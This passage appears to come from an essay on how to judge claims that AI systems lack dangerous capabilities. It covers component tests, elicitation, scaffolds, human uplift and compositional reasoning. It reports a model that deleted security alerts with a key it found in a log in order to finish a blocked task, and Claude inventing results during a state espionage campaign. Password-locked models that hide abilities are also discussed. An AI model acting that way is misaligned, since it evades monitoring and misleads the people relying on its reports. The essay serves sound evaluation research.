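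The system may also do the task without using the supposed part. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. At school, people learn to add the 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The model instead uses one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combines them to get 95. When asked how it did the sum, it describes carrying the 1. An evaluator who treated carrying as a necessary component of addition would have been testing for a step that this model doesn't use, and the model's explanation would have made the mistake harder to notice.

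Millière and Rathkopf argue that whether a system has an ability depends on whether its method works generally, not on whether the method is familiar. A system that only looks up sums in a memorised table would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum that isn't in the table. Generality is also useful to check for dangerous tasks, because a system that completes one attack by an unusual method may or may not be able to complete the next.

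Evaluators can sometimes tell these explanations apart by interfering while the system does the whole task. For example, they could insert an error halfway through a program the system is writing. If the system fixes the error, it can correct errors in that context. If it doesn't, it probably lacks that ability, or at least doesn't use it. To find out whether a step plays any role at all, evaluators may have to look inside the model, which is slow. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding the results for a few dozen words takes hours.

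If the system has already completed the dangerous task, the reason it failed the component test hardly matters, because the argument that it can't do the task has already failed. The reason does matter when evaluators have tested only the component, or when they want to know whether the system could complete a harder version of the task.

In one of OpenAI's network scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to learn a network's detection rules and use them to avoid setting off alerts. It set off too many, and the environment blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted them, and completed the task. After OpenAI closed that hole, the model failed, and OpenAI recorded the scenario as a failure. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the model can avoid detection as intended. But it is much weaker evidence that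 the model can't complete an operation on a monitored network, since OpenAI itself describes the trick as realistic and a real network may also have a hole.

### What a good negative result needs

A laboratory test that finds nothing is convincing only if it would have found something that was there. Scientists check this by running the same test on a *positive control*, a sample they know to be positive. ARC Evals similarly proposes putting a reference model through the whole procedure and checking that its score is about what one would expect. It also suggests trying the procedure on a *password-locked* model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure doesn't bring out the hidden ability, evaluators have less reason to trust a low score from the system they care about.

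The pattern of scores can also serve as a rough control. An agent should almost always succeed on the easiest tasks and succeed less often as tasks get harder. If it fails even easy tasks, ARC Evals suspects a problem with the elicitation.

Giving a model partial assistance can also make a failed test much more informative. One of OpenAI's scenarios required a model to reverse-engineer a program and exploit it. Earlier models could complete the scenario only if OpenAI supplied certain memory addresses. Their success with this hint showed that the environment worked and that they could do the rest, so they probably failed without it because they couldn't find the addresses.

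Testing for a component should also involve several formats, because a single format may require something unrelated to the component. An evaluator could ask the system about a procedure and have it carry out the procedure both in isolation and as part of a longer task. The results may disagree, and a written test alone could overstate an ability as well as understate it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that explain a method perfectly but can't carry it out reliably, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports models that pass a benchmark on a concept while holding conflicting versions of it. The test should also give the system the tools it would have in real use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may write a correct algorithm and then fail to follow it, a problem that disappears if the model can run the code.

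Comparisons with people need similar care. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study of complex sentences in which people did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. If evaluators set a danger threshold at the level of a group such as junior security professionals, the model should get at least as much preparation as the professionals did.

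Evaluators should also report which version of the model they used, what training and tools it had, how many attempts it made, and how large its budget was, so that readers can judge whether an attacker would be likely to try much harder. For example, Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, reported that it gave the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge and told the model to resume when it gave up or asked for hints. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score. Performance that has stopped improving as the budget grows is better evidence of inability than performance that is still rising, though they warn that a plateau may also be a result of the method.

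ARC Evals proposes that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to do so. This helps because people who have just spent weeks on an agent are not the best judges of what they overlooked.

Finally, the result should be below the level that the dangerous task requires by a margin that allows for elicitation nobody has tried yet. If the dangerous level on a benchmark is 50%, a score of 40% gives little assurance, because another team once raised a score from 40% to 92% in five weeks. For components where even rare success is dangerous, the margin has to apply to the upper bound on the success rate. In the ten-stage attack, a single run without retries required the weak stage's success rate to stay below 0.26%. If better elicitation might double the system's success rate, the bound has to be below 0.13%, which takes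 about 2,300 consecutive failures instead of 1,150. Those failures would still have to come from independent trials on suitably varied tasks.

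## Parts supplied by tools, people and other models

Whether an AI system lacks a component capability depends on what counts as the system, which could be the model alone, the model with a scaffold, the model with the person using it, or several models working together. Similarly, someone who knows no Portuguese can still read a Portuguese letter with a translation app or a bilingual friend, so whether they "can read Portuguese letters" depends on whether that help counts.

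In the earlier example of stealing a company's customer records, both known routes required A, the ability to locate and copy the records inside the network. Suppose a model has every other component but fails an accurate test of A. The conclusion depends on what the evaluator counts as part of the system.

| What counts as the system | What the evaluator still has to show | Could it steal the records? |
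|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Nothing more | No |
| The model with a scaffold | No software in the scaffold can locate and copy the records | Yes, if the scaffold includes a program that does this |
| The model with a user | The user can't locate and copy the records | Probably not with a novice, but perhaps with a former administrator of the network |
| Several models | None of the other models can do it | Yes, if one of them can and the models can work together |

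The claim in the first row is the easiest to establish and the least useful. A language model on its own only produces text, so it can't attack anything unless some software passes its commands to a computer. An evaluator who drew the boundary around the model alone could declare every model incapable without running a test. If the boundary is wider, the failed test supports only the absence premise, and the evaluator needs separate evidence for the no-substitute premise.

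### Software that carries out the plan

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) measured how much software can change what a model achieves. They built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 computers each, based on published attack reports and common network designs. The goal was to copy out important files in ten networks and to take control of important machines in the other 30. Either goal required an attacker to work through several machines.

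Claude Sonnet 4 attempted every network in two arrangements, with five trials of up to 75 minutes in each. In the first, the model wrote its own commands, using a prompt the researchers had prepared with an expert. In the second, it chose from five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software turned each choice into commands. The software also suggested possible routes and recorded what the attack had found.

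| Result with the same model | Own commands | Software layer |
|---|---|---|
| Networks where it reached a target in at least one of five trials | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Networks where it reached a target in all five trials | 0 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Networks where the five trials together reached every target | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

The first column predicts reasonably well what the model can do when it writes its own commands, but very poorly what it can do with the software layer.

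Singer and colleagues tested which parts of the software mattered by changing one thing at a time on ten of the networks. Changing the model made fairly little difference. With the full software, each of ten models, some of them small and cheap, succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. But when the researchers replaced the five broad tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, none of the models succeeded on any network. The smaller actions included running a known exploit, so writing faulty exploits was not the models' only problem. They also seem to have needed help combining small actions into complete steps.

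In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the planning, and other copies of it replaced the conventional software that carried out the five kinds of task, with at most ten interactions per task. This system failed on all three networks tested. When a copy handled only movement between machines and conventional software did the other tasks, the system succeeded on all three. The model could therefore move between machines well enough on these networks, but an evaluator would not have learned this from the failure of the all-model system.

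It is hard to tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from the software. Caldera, an existing attack tool that uses no language model, made little progress on the ten networks despite its library of more than 1,000 actions. That suggests automation alone was not enough, but Caldera differs from the researchers' software in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model added.

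The test networks also had no defenders and only publicly known weaknesses. The researchers designed both the networks and the software, so the two may have fit together unusually well. The results are therefore weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies, but much stronger evidence that testing a model that writes its own commands can miss what it could do with better software. Singer and colleagues have published their code, so evaluators can't assume that attackers would have to build such software themselves.

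### Skills the user already has

A model's poor French doesn't stop a fraudster who is fluent in French, because the user can supply skills the model lacks. An assessment should therefore check whether the model's and the user's components together include every part of at least one route. If they do, and the user's components alone do not, the model makes the task newly possible for that user.

Suppose three people consider using a model to steal records. The model can find software flaws (B) and write code to exploit them (C), but it can't locate and copy the records (A) or trick an employee into revealing a password (D). Stealing the records through a software flaw requires A, B and C, while stealing them with a password requires A and D.

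| User | Relevant skills | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | None | No route | No route |
| Former network administrator | A | No route | Software route |
| Experienced fraudster | A and D | Password route | Both routes |

The model has the same abilities in every row and fails the same two component tests. The novice still can't steal the records with its help, and the fraudster already could. But the administrator couldn't steal them before and now can, even though the model failed half the tests.

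An inability claim therefore has to specify who is using the model. "The model cannot enable this theft" could mean that it can't do so for a novice, for a security professional, or for anyone at all, and each version requires different evidence. Ranking users from novice to expert is a useful start, but it can hide gaps like those of an administrator who knows one company's network extremely well but has never written an exploit.

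CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 article by an intern at the Washington think tank, describes the actor's position using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are what the actor already has, such as expertise, money, materials and access, and AI may add some of the missing ones. The article recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. The analogy shows why a single score can't settle the question, but it misleadingly suggests that more of anything brings the actor closer to the gate. Someone with nine of ten necessary parts may be stuck until they get the tenth.

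### The division of labour in a real campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which people, software and a model supplied different parts. In September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

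| Source | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Human operators | Choosing targets, persuading Claude to take part by claiming to be security testers, approving the main steps, deciding which data to take |
| Claude | Exploring networks, finding and exploiting weaknesses, moving between systems, sorting stolen data |
| The group's scaffold | Dividing the attack into small tasks, tracking progress, combining results from different sessions |
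| Existing security tools | Specialised jobs such as scanning networks and cracking passwords |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to get in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

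The operators did a small share of the work, but the campaign may still have needed them. Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented results, so its claims needed careful checking. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that turned out not to work. Anthropic calls such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If evaluators had tested whether Claude could run the whole campaign unaided, it might well have failed for this reason. That result would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have shown that the targets were safe, because the group had people who could check Claude's claims.

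People could fill this gap because the campaign needed their decisions only occasionally. At its busiest, the operation made several requests per second, too fast for a person to supply a skill that every request required. A substitute therefore has to be fast enough for the stage it fills. A person can replace a model when a decision can take ten minutes, but not when a defender will respond within seconds.

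Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it could see only the group's use of Claude. It inferred the division of labour partly from the pace and volume of requests, so the percentages are rough. The account also doesn't show what the group could have done without Claude. A well-resourced state group might have carried out some of the same intrusions with more staff, in which case Claude mainly saved labour.

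Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same approach had spread to every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In the operations it covers, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the systems took. Publicly available software now reproduces much of the scaffold that the 2025 group had to build. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are, but they give reason to doubt that a lone attacker will have no scaffold.

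An attacker's own skill is also not a reliable guide to how dangerous they are with a model. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score based on the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other parts of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of their variation.

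The group behind the 2025 campaign received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many attack techniques as its 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold that linked the techniques. The score measures how concerning a case is, not whether the attack succeeded. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, so the correlation could be different among attackers who avoided detection.

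### Several models together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a combination of models can produce harmful results at much higher rates than any of the models alone, and that testing models one at a time is therefore inadequate.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a simple mathematical model of how a combination can be dangerous when its parts are not. The model consists of capabilities and rules. Each rule has a set of inputs and a set of outputs, and it applies only when all its inputs are present. The rules form a *directed hypergraph*, a network in which one arrow can start from several points.

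One finds which capabilities an agent can reach by starting with the set it has, applying every rule whose inputs are in the set, adding the outputs to it, and repeating until nothing new appears. The result is the *closure* of the starting set. The agent counts as safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The smallest dangerous case has two ordinary capabilities, u₁ and u₂, one forbidden capability, f, and a single rule:

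{u₁, u₂} → {f}

| Who is acting | Starting set | Does the rule fire? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | {u₁} | No, because u₂ is missing | {u₁} | Yes |
| Second agent | {u₂} | No, because u₁ is missing | {u₂} | Yes |
| Both together | {u₁, u₂} | Yes | {u₁, u₂, f} | No |

Many safe-deposit boxes work this way. The customer has one key, the bank has another, and the box opens only with both. The fact that neither can open it alone does not show that they can't open it together.

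The inability argument is sound for each agent acting alone. Each ordinary capability is a cut set by itself, meaning that its absence is enough to block the composite capability, but each agent can supply the one the other lacks. The no-substitute premise is therefore false once the other agent is available. The tests of the individual agents were accurate, but the evaluator used them to judge what the two agents could do together.

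A network diagram in which each arrow leads from one capability to another can't represent this failure unless it includes extra points for combinations of capabilities. If every arrow starts from a single capability, two agents together can't reach any capability that neither could reach alone. A safety check that uses only such arrows would therefore miss the danger.

With ten agents, there are 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. If the model is right that extra capabilities never make an unsafe set safe, an evaluator would not need to check them all, because if all ten agents together are safe, every smaller group is too. Deciding what to include is harder. An attacker may have access to hundreds of models and tools, and all of them together are unlikely to be safe. The evaluator would then have to show that the attacker can't get or combine the ones that make the set unsafe.

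Spera's paper is a single-author preprint with a patent pending on its methods. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics behind the main result is not new, and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. The three-capability case is easy to check by hand, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the paper. This matters because the case contradicts another of the paper's theorems, which implies that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Adding u₂ to an empty set brings one new capability, u₂ itself, but adding it to {u₁} brings two, u₂ and f.

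Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public datasets, and found joint dependencies in 42.6% of them (47.4% in the first dataset and 36.5% in the second). A program inferred the dependencies in the first dataset, and people checked a sample. The paper plans a replication on two more datasets but reports no results from it yet. The figure suggests that tasks involving several tools often have steps that need more than one input. Most joint dependencies lead to something harmless, such as a travel booking that needs both a price and a date, so the figure is not the share of combinations of safe agents that are dangerous.

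### Parts that are hard to supply

Some missing parts are hard to obtain. CSIS points out that a model can explain how to enrich uranium but can't provide the uranium or the centrifuges. Biology has similar limits. The CSIS article cites King and colleagues (2026), who used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The model did not supply the expert researchers, DNA synthesis or extensive laboratory work that the project also needed.

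Written instructions are much easier to supply than laboratory work. In another study that CSIS cites, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with an AI model as with the internet alone. The study did not test laboratory performance, which a separate wet-laboratory trial measured.

A missing material can support an inability argument if every route to the harm requires it and the actor can't get it. The second condition depends on the actor. In a 2025 paper on nuclear proliferation, Allison and Herzog argue that AI may reduce the knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear facilities. Lack of fissile material is a serious obstacle for an ordinary person, but an evaluator can't assume the same obstacle for a state that can produce its own.

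The evaluator also has to consider whether the actor could buy or steal what is missing, or trick someone into handing it over, perhaps with the model's help. A model that can't make a restricted chemical might still help someone write a convincing order for it. The argument is therefore stronger if suppliers check their customers carefully, and it can weaken even if the model doesn't change. According to CSIS, the US government had not finished updating its framework for screening synthetic DNA orders a year after the update was due.

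Physical materials are easier to control than skills or software because a supplier who hands over a kilogram of uranium has a kilogram less, while software can spread to thousands of attackers without anyone losing a copy. Restricted access can resemble either. Anyone who learns a password can pass it on. A computer with no outside connection is much better protected if using it requires entering a guarded building, though an employee who works there already has that access.

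When a missing component does prevent an attack, the model's failure on a component test may have little to do with it. If an attacker can't get fissile material, even a model that passed every test of nuclear knowledge would not give them a weapon. The relevant evidence is who holds the material and how well they guard it. This argument is harder to make for cyberattacks, because an attacker can often carry out the whole attack online with software that is easy to copy.

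## Why having all the parts may not give the whole

A cook who can make a good soup, roast and sauce may still lack the timing to serve all three at eight o'clock. A list of the dinner's parts would probably name the three dishes and leave out timing.

A complete list of components is a path set, meaning that any system with every component on the list can complete the whole task. If a system passes every component test but fails the end-to-end test, the list may be incomplete, the system may be too unreliable at the components, so that errors accumulate along the chain, or the end-to-end test may be broken. The chain formula helps separate these cases. A system that succeeds at each of five stages 95% of the time should complete the task about 77% of the time. If it completes the task only 10% of the time, and evaluators have checked that the test works, something is probably missing from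 the list.

A system that has every listed part but fails at the whole task often lacks an ability that isn't listed as a stage, such as planning, choosing the right skill, keeping track of what has happened so far, or recovering from a mistake. Calling this "the ability to combine the listed parts" only restates the result. The explanation becomes useful when evaluators can test the missing ability separately, as a restaurant could test a cook's timing with a different menu.

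A test of this kind may be the strongest component test available. Capable systems usually already have the abilities that every route requires, but keeping track of a long task is an exception. Every route with many dependent steps requires it, and a model can lack it while passing tests of the individual steps. The weak point is the premise that nothing can substitute for this ability, because software can do much of the planning and record-keeping, as in the experiments by Singer and colleagues.

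### Both parts right and the whole wrong

Press and colleagues (2022) found that models in the GPT-3 family often failed questions that combined two facts, even when they could supply each fact separately. For example, a model might correctly name a book's author and state when that person was born, but give the wrong answer when asked for the birth year of the book's author. The *compositionality gap* is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, out of those where it gets both parts right. Dziri and colleagues (2023) represented multi-step calculations as graphs of steps and showed that performance can fall as the graph becomes more complex.

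Those models are now obsolete, but the gap persists in newer ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks with 100 questions each, including translating a word's opposite into Spanish and naming the capital of the country where a park is.

| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from the smallest model to the largest | 72% to 39% |
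| OLMo 2, from the smallest model to the largest | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering | 41% to 31% |
| GPT-4o, then o4-mini, which reasons before answering | 49% to 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but with diminishing returns, and the largest Llama 3 model did no better than one about a sixth of its size. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap a lot in one comparison and a little in the other. This may be because the other models had nowhere to write down the intermediate answer, in which case the missing part was working space. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that it is hard to know what caused the improvement because OpenAI's models are proprietary.

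They also tested a small Llama 3 model on a wider set of tasks. How often it got all the parts of a task right did not correlate with how often it also got the combination right, so component scores were almost useless for predicting which combined tasks it could do.

The researchers then looked for the intermediate answer inside the model when it got the combination right. They could usually find the English opposite before the Spanish translation, but when the model gave a film director's year of birth, they found no trace of the director's name. Their method can miss information stored in another form, but the result suggests that a model may answer a two-part question without going through both parts. If so, a model that fails one part might still be able to answer the whole question.

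### Whether training teaches models to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment in which they knew exactly which parts a model had. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They taught all 25 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways.

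The researchers trained some copies with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They trained another with *rejection fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate its own correct solutions. The training problems used either single functions or one function applied to the output of another. The tests combined functions that the researchers had left out of this second stage of training.

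| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The copy in the first row got single functions right about 90% of the time. If occasional errors had been its only weakness, it should have solved about 81% of the two-function problems and 73% of the three-function problems. Its actual scores were so much lower that it must have lacked something else.

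Yuan and colleagues had another AI model classify the answers to the three-function problems. More than half of this copy's answers ignored that there were several functions to apply, and more than a third misunderstood how the functions fit together. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model no longer ignored the combination, and most of its remaining mistakes were in applying a single function. The training had supplied the missing part, the ability to combine functions, without teaching the model any new functions.

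The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on the string problems, including pairs, it solved 35% without further Countdown practice. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely. If this holds for larger models and realistic tasks, training a model to combine harmless skills could make it better at a dangerous composite task without changing its component scores. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial problems may not capture real reasoning, where skills are harder to separate.

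In other experiments, too, practising the parts was not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but struggled with problems that required two together. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes models trained on pairs of linked problems and then tested on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with 30 billion scored 78%, compared with 58%. Even without training on pairs, these models could often combine what they knew, so the near-zero scores in the string experiment are not typical of every task.

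Researchers agree less on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has no earlier examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a smaller model to solve arithmetic problems written in unfamiliar symbols, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if its earlier training had included chains of two, but not at all if that training had included only single problems, even though the model had the individual skills.

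The researchers note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Starting difficulty may explain part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model occasionally solved, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with longer chains. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen when a model always fails. The models also differed in size, so the two experiments can't settle the question. It matters to evaluators because a model that combines skills on 1% of attempts may be much closer to doing so reliably than one that never does.

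### Why perfect component scores are not enough

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explain mathematically why accuracy on parts may not carry over to the whole. Their main result is an upper bound:

P(the whole fails) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on the component test, and C measures how poorly that test covers the situations that arise during the whole task. Each situation has a ratio, which is the number of times it is expected to arise in a run of the whole task (assuming no earlier mistakes) divided by the share of test items that feature it. C is the largest of these ratios.

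Suppose a model gets 99.9% of the items on a component test right, so ε is 0.001. It fails only on inputs in an unusual format, which make up one in a thousand test items. If every run of the whole task includes that format once, C is 1,000 and the bound is 100%. The model would fail every run, despite its nearly perfect component score.

Some situations in the whole task never appear in the component test. For example, a model may have to choose between two steps that could both be done next, whereas a component test presents one step at a time. He et al. point out that even perfect component accuracy then guarantees nothing about performance on the whole task.

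One test of this used operations on data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. When a task split into branches whose results had to be merged later, models were almost perfect at the individual operations. But on longer versions of the whole task, the score of the model that had practised only individual operations soon fell to almost zero. Practising whole tasks helped considerably, though that model also did much worse as the tasks grew. In general, models that practised whole tasks became better at the individual operations or stayed about as good, while practising only the operations did little to improve performance on whole tasks.

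He and colleagues also show when one can argue in the other direction. If a mistake at the first step makes success impossible, a system must fail the whole task at least as often as it fails that step, so a 99% failure rate at the step implies a failure rate of at least 99% overall. This is the inference from a missing part, and the assumption that nothing can make up for the mistake serves as both the necessity and no-substitute premises.

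### Conditions for combining parts

These experiments suggest four conditions that a system has to meet before its components add up to a composite capability.

The output of each part has to be usable as the input to the next. He and colleagues found that models trained on single operations gained little on tasks that switched between inserting and deleting items. Similarly, in a cyberattack, a program that scans a network may produce a report that the system can't turn into a plan for getting in.

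A system must also decide which skill to use and when. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies two crucial abilities, recognising that a task combines skills and matching those skills to its steps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model two methods of solving arithmetic problems, each suited to a different type of problem, but the model at first chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the harder problems from 47% to 96%. The researchers attribute most of the gain to learning which method to use, which took only about 40 training steps.

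The system needs enough memory and time, because a result from an early step may not be useful until much later. The parts also have to be reliable enough, given the number of steps and the chances to recover from errors, for the whole to succeed often enough to matter.

An evaluator can test each condition using components that the system already has.

| Condition | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Compatible inputs and outputs | Start each stage from the system's own earlier output, not from a clean example |
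| A controller that can choose and order the parts | Supply working tools for every step, but don't say which to use or in what order |
| Enough memory and time | Put many unrelated steps between finding a piece of information and needing it |
| Tolerable error rates | Lengthen the task while keeping each step equally difficult |

A system that fails one of these tests by a wide margin would probably struggle with any long task that depends on the same condition, including tasks the evaluator hasn't thought of, unless software or a person makes up for the weakness.

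### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, a person usually has to carry out what a model describes. According to CSIS, the AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had passed expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests and outperformed experts on some troubleshooting tasks. Models also help novices with written and computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the group without models scored slightly higher.

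*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of help carries over to a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from mid-2025. Participants had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, without protocols or human guidance, to attempt five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each participant was in.

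The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). No difference on an individual task was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without.

This null result does not rule out a large effect in either direction. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models reducing the completion rate from 6.6% to about 2%, or raising it to about 17%, but are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had little power. They calculated that it had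 a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so this is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would give. People with AI access also tended to get further through the steps of each task, which could matter if they had more time.

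Nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial doesn't show that novices can't do such work. But they didn't carry out the whole process. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and supplied the DNA for the virus task instead of having participants use what they had made. The trial measured several components in one laboratory, and joining them might have been harder. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because newer models, better tools and more practised users could all increase the benefit.

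### The dispute over hands-on knowledge

A common explanation for the gap between written tests and laboratory work is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. CSIS lists tacit technique among the things a person still needs after getting a written protocol, and Hong and colleagues say that existing biology benchmarks don't capture it. If every route to a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge that a novice lacks and a model's written advice can't supply, a novice with a model can't make one.

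Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject this reasoning in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research organisation RAND. They argue that safety assessments have no good grounds for relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about their paper, explains that they divide what people call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that models might be able to put guidance on each into words. Harvard's Belfer Center similarly says that models and open-source biological tools can help users substitute for knowledge that was previously tacit.

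Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses and built a bomb. He had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on online sources. His case is a good counterexample to the claim that dangerous technical work always requires an apprenticeship. It is weaker evidence about biology, even though Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work for animal viruses. A single success also doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

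They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the models' guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. This goes further than the evidence, because accurate instructions are only one component, and the conversations did not test whether a novice could follow them. The laboratory trial is useful despite its small number of successes, because passing a test of one component doesn't establish the whole capability.

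The trial partly supports both sides. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn sterile technique and visual judgement from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded without one. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos may convey some of what written advice can't. Participants could also try as often as they liked. Hands-on skill may well be necessary for this task, but many novices could acquire it within eight weeks, so the premise that they lacked it was true at the start of the trial but false by the end.

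Assembling DNA proved much harder than expected, partly because models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could correct these errors, since the knowledge involved can be written down. Assessors who attributed every failure to tacit knowledge would therefore overestimate how long the barrier would last. The trial can't show how much incorrect information and lack of manual skill each contributed, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and had to complete some before starting others. Another trial could separate the two by giving some novices a correct written design and others supervised practice, then comparing how far each group got.

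## How certain the conclusion is and how long it holds

An evaluator who argues from a missing component is rarely certain of all three premises. They might be 95% sure that the component is necessary, 90% sure that the system lacks it, and 85% sure that nothing else will supply it. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how uncertainty about an argument's premises affects the certainty of its conclusion.

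### Adams's bound

The *uncertainty* of a statement is the probability that it is false, so a premise with a probability of 95% has an uncertainty of 5%. Adams and Levine state the basic result, which is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties:

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + U(premise 3)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Suppes first established this in 1966. In the example, the uncertainties of 5%, 10% and 15% add up to 30%, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 70%.

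Suppose there are 100 equally likely possibilities. The necessity premise is false in 5 of them, the absence premise in 10 and the no-substitute premise in 15. If these cases never overlap, 30 possibilities contain a false premise. In the other 70, every premise is true, and because the argument is valid, so is the conclusion.

The 70% is a lower bound on the probability that the conclusion is true, for two reasons. First, the doubts about the three premises may overlap. All three premises would be true in about 73 of the 100 possibilities if the doubts are independent, and in as many as 85 if the premises tend to be false together. Second, the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. A system might have a way around the missing component and still fail because it lacks something else. The argument alone therefore establishes only that the true probability is between 70% and 100%.

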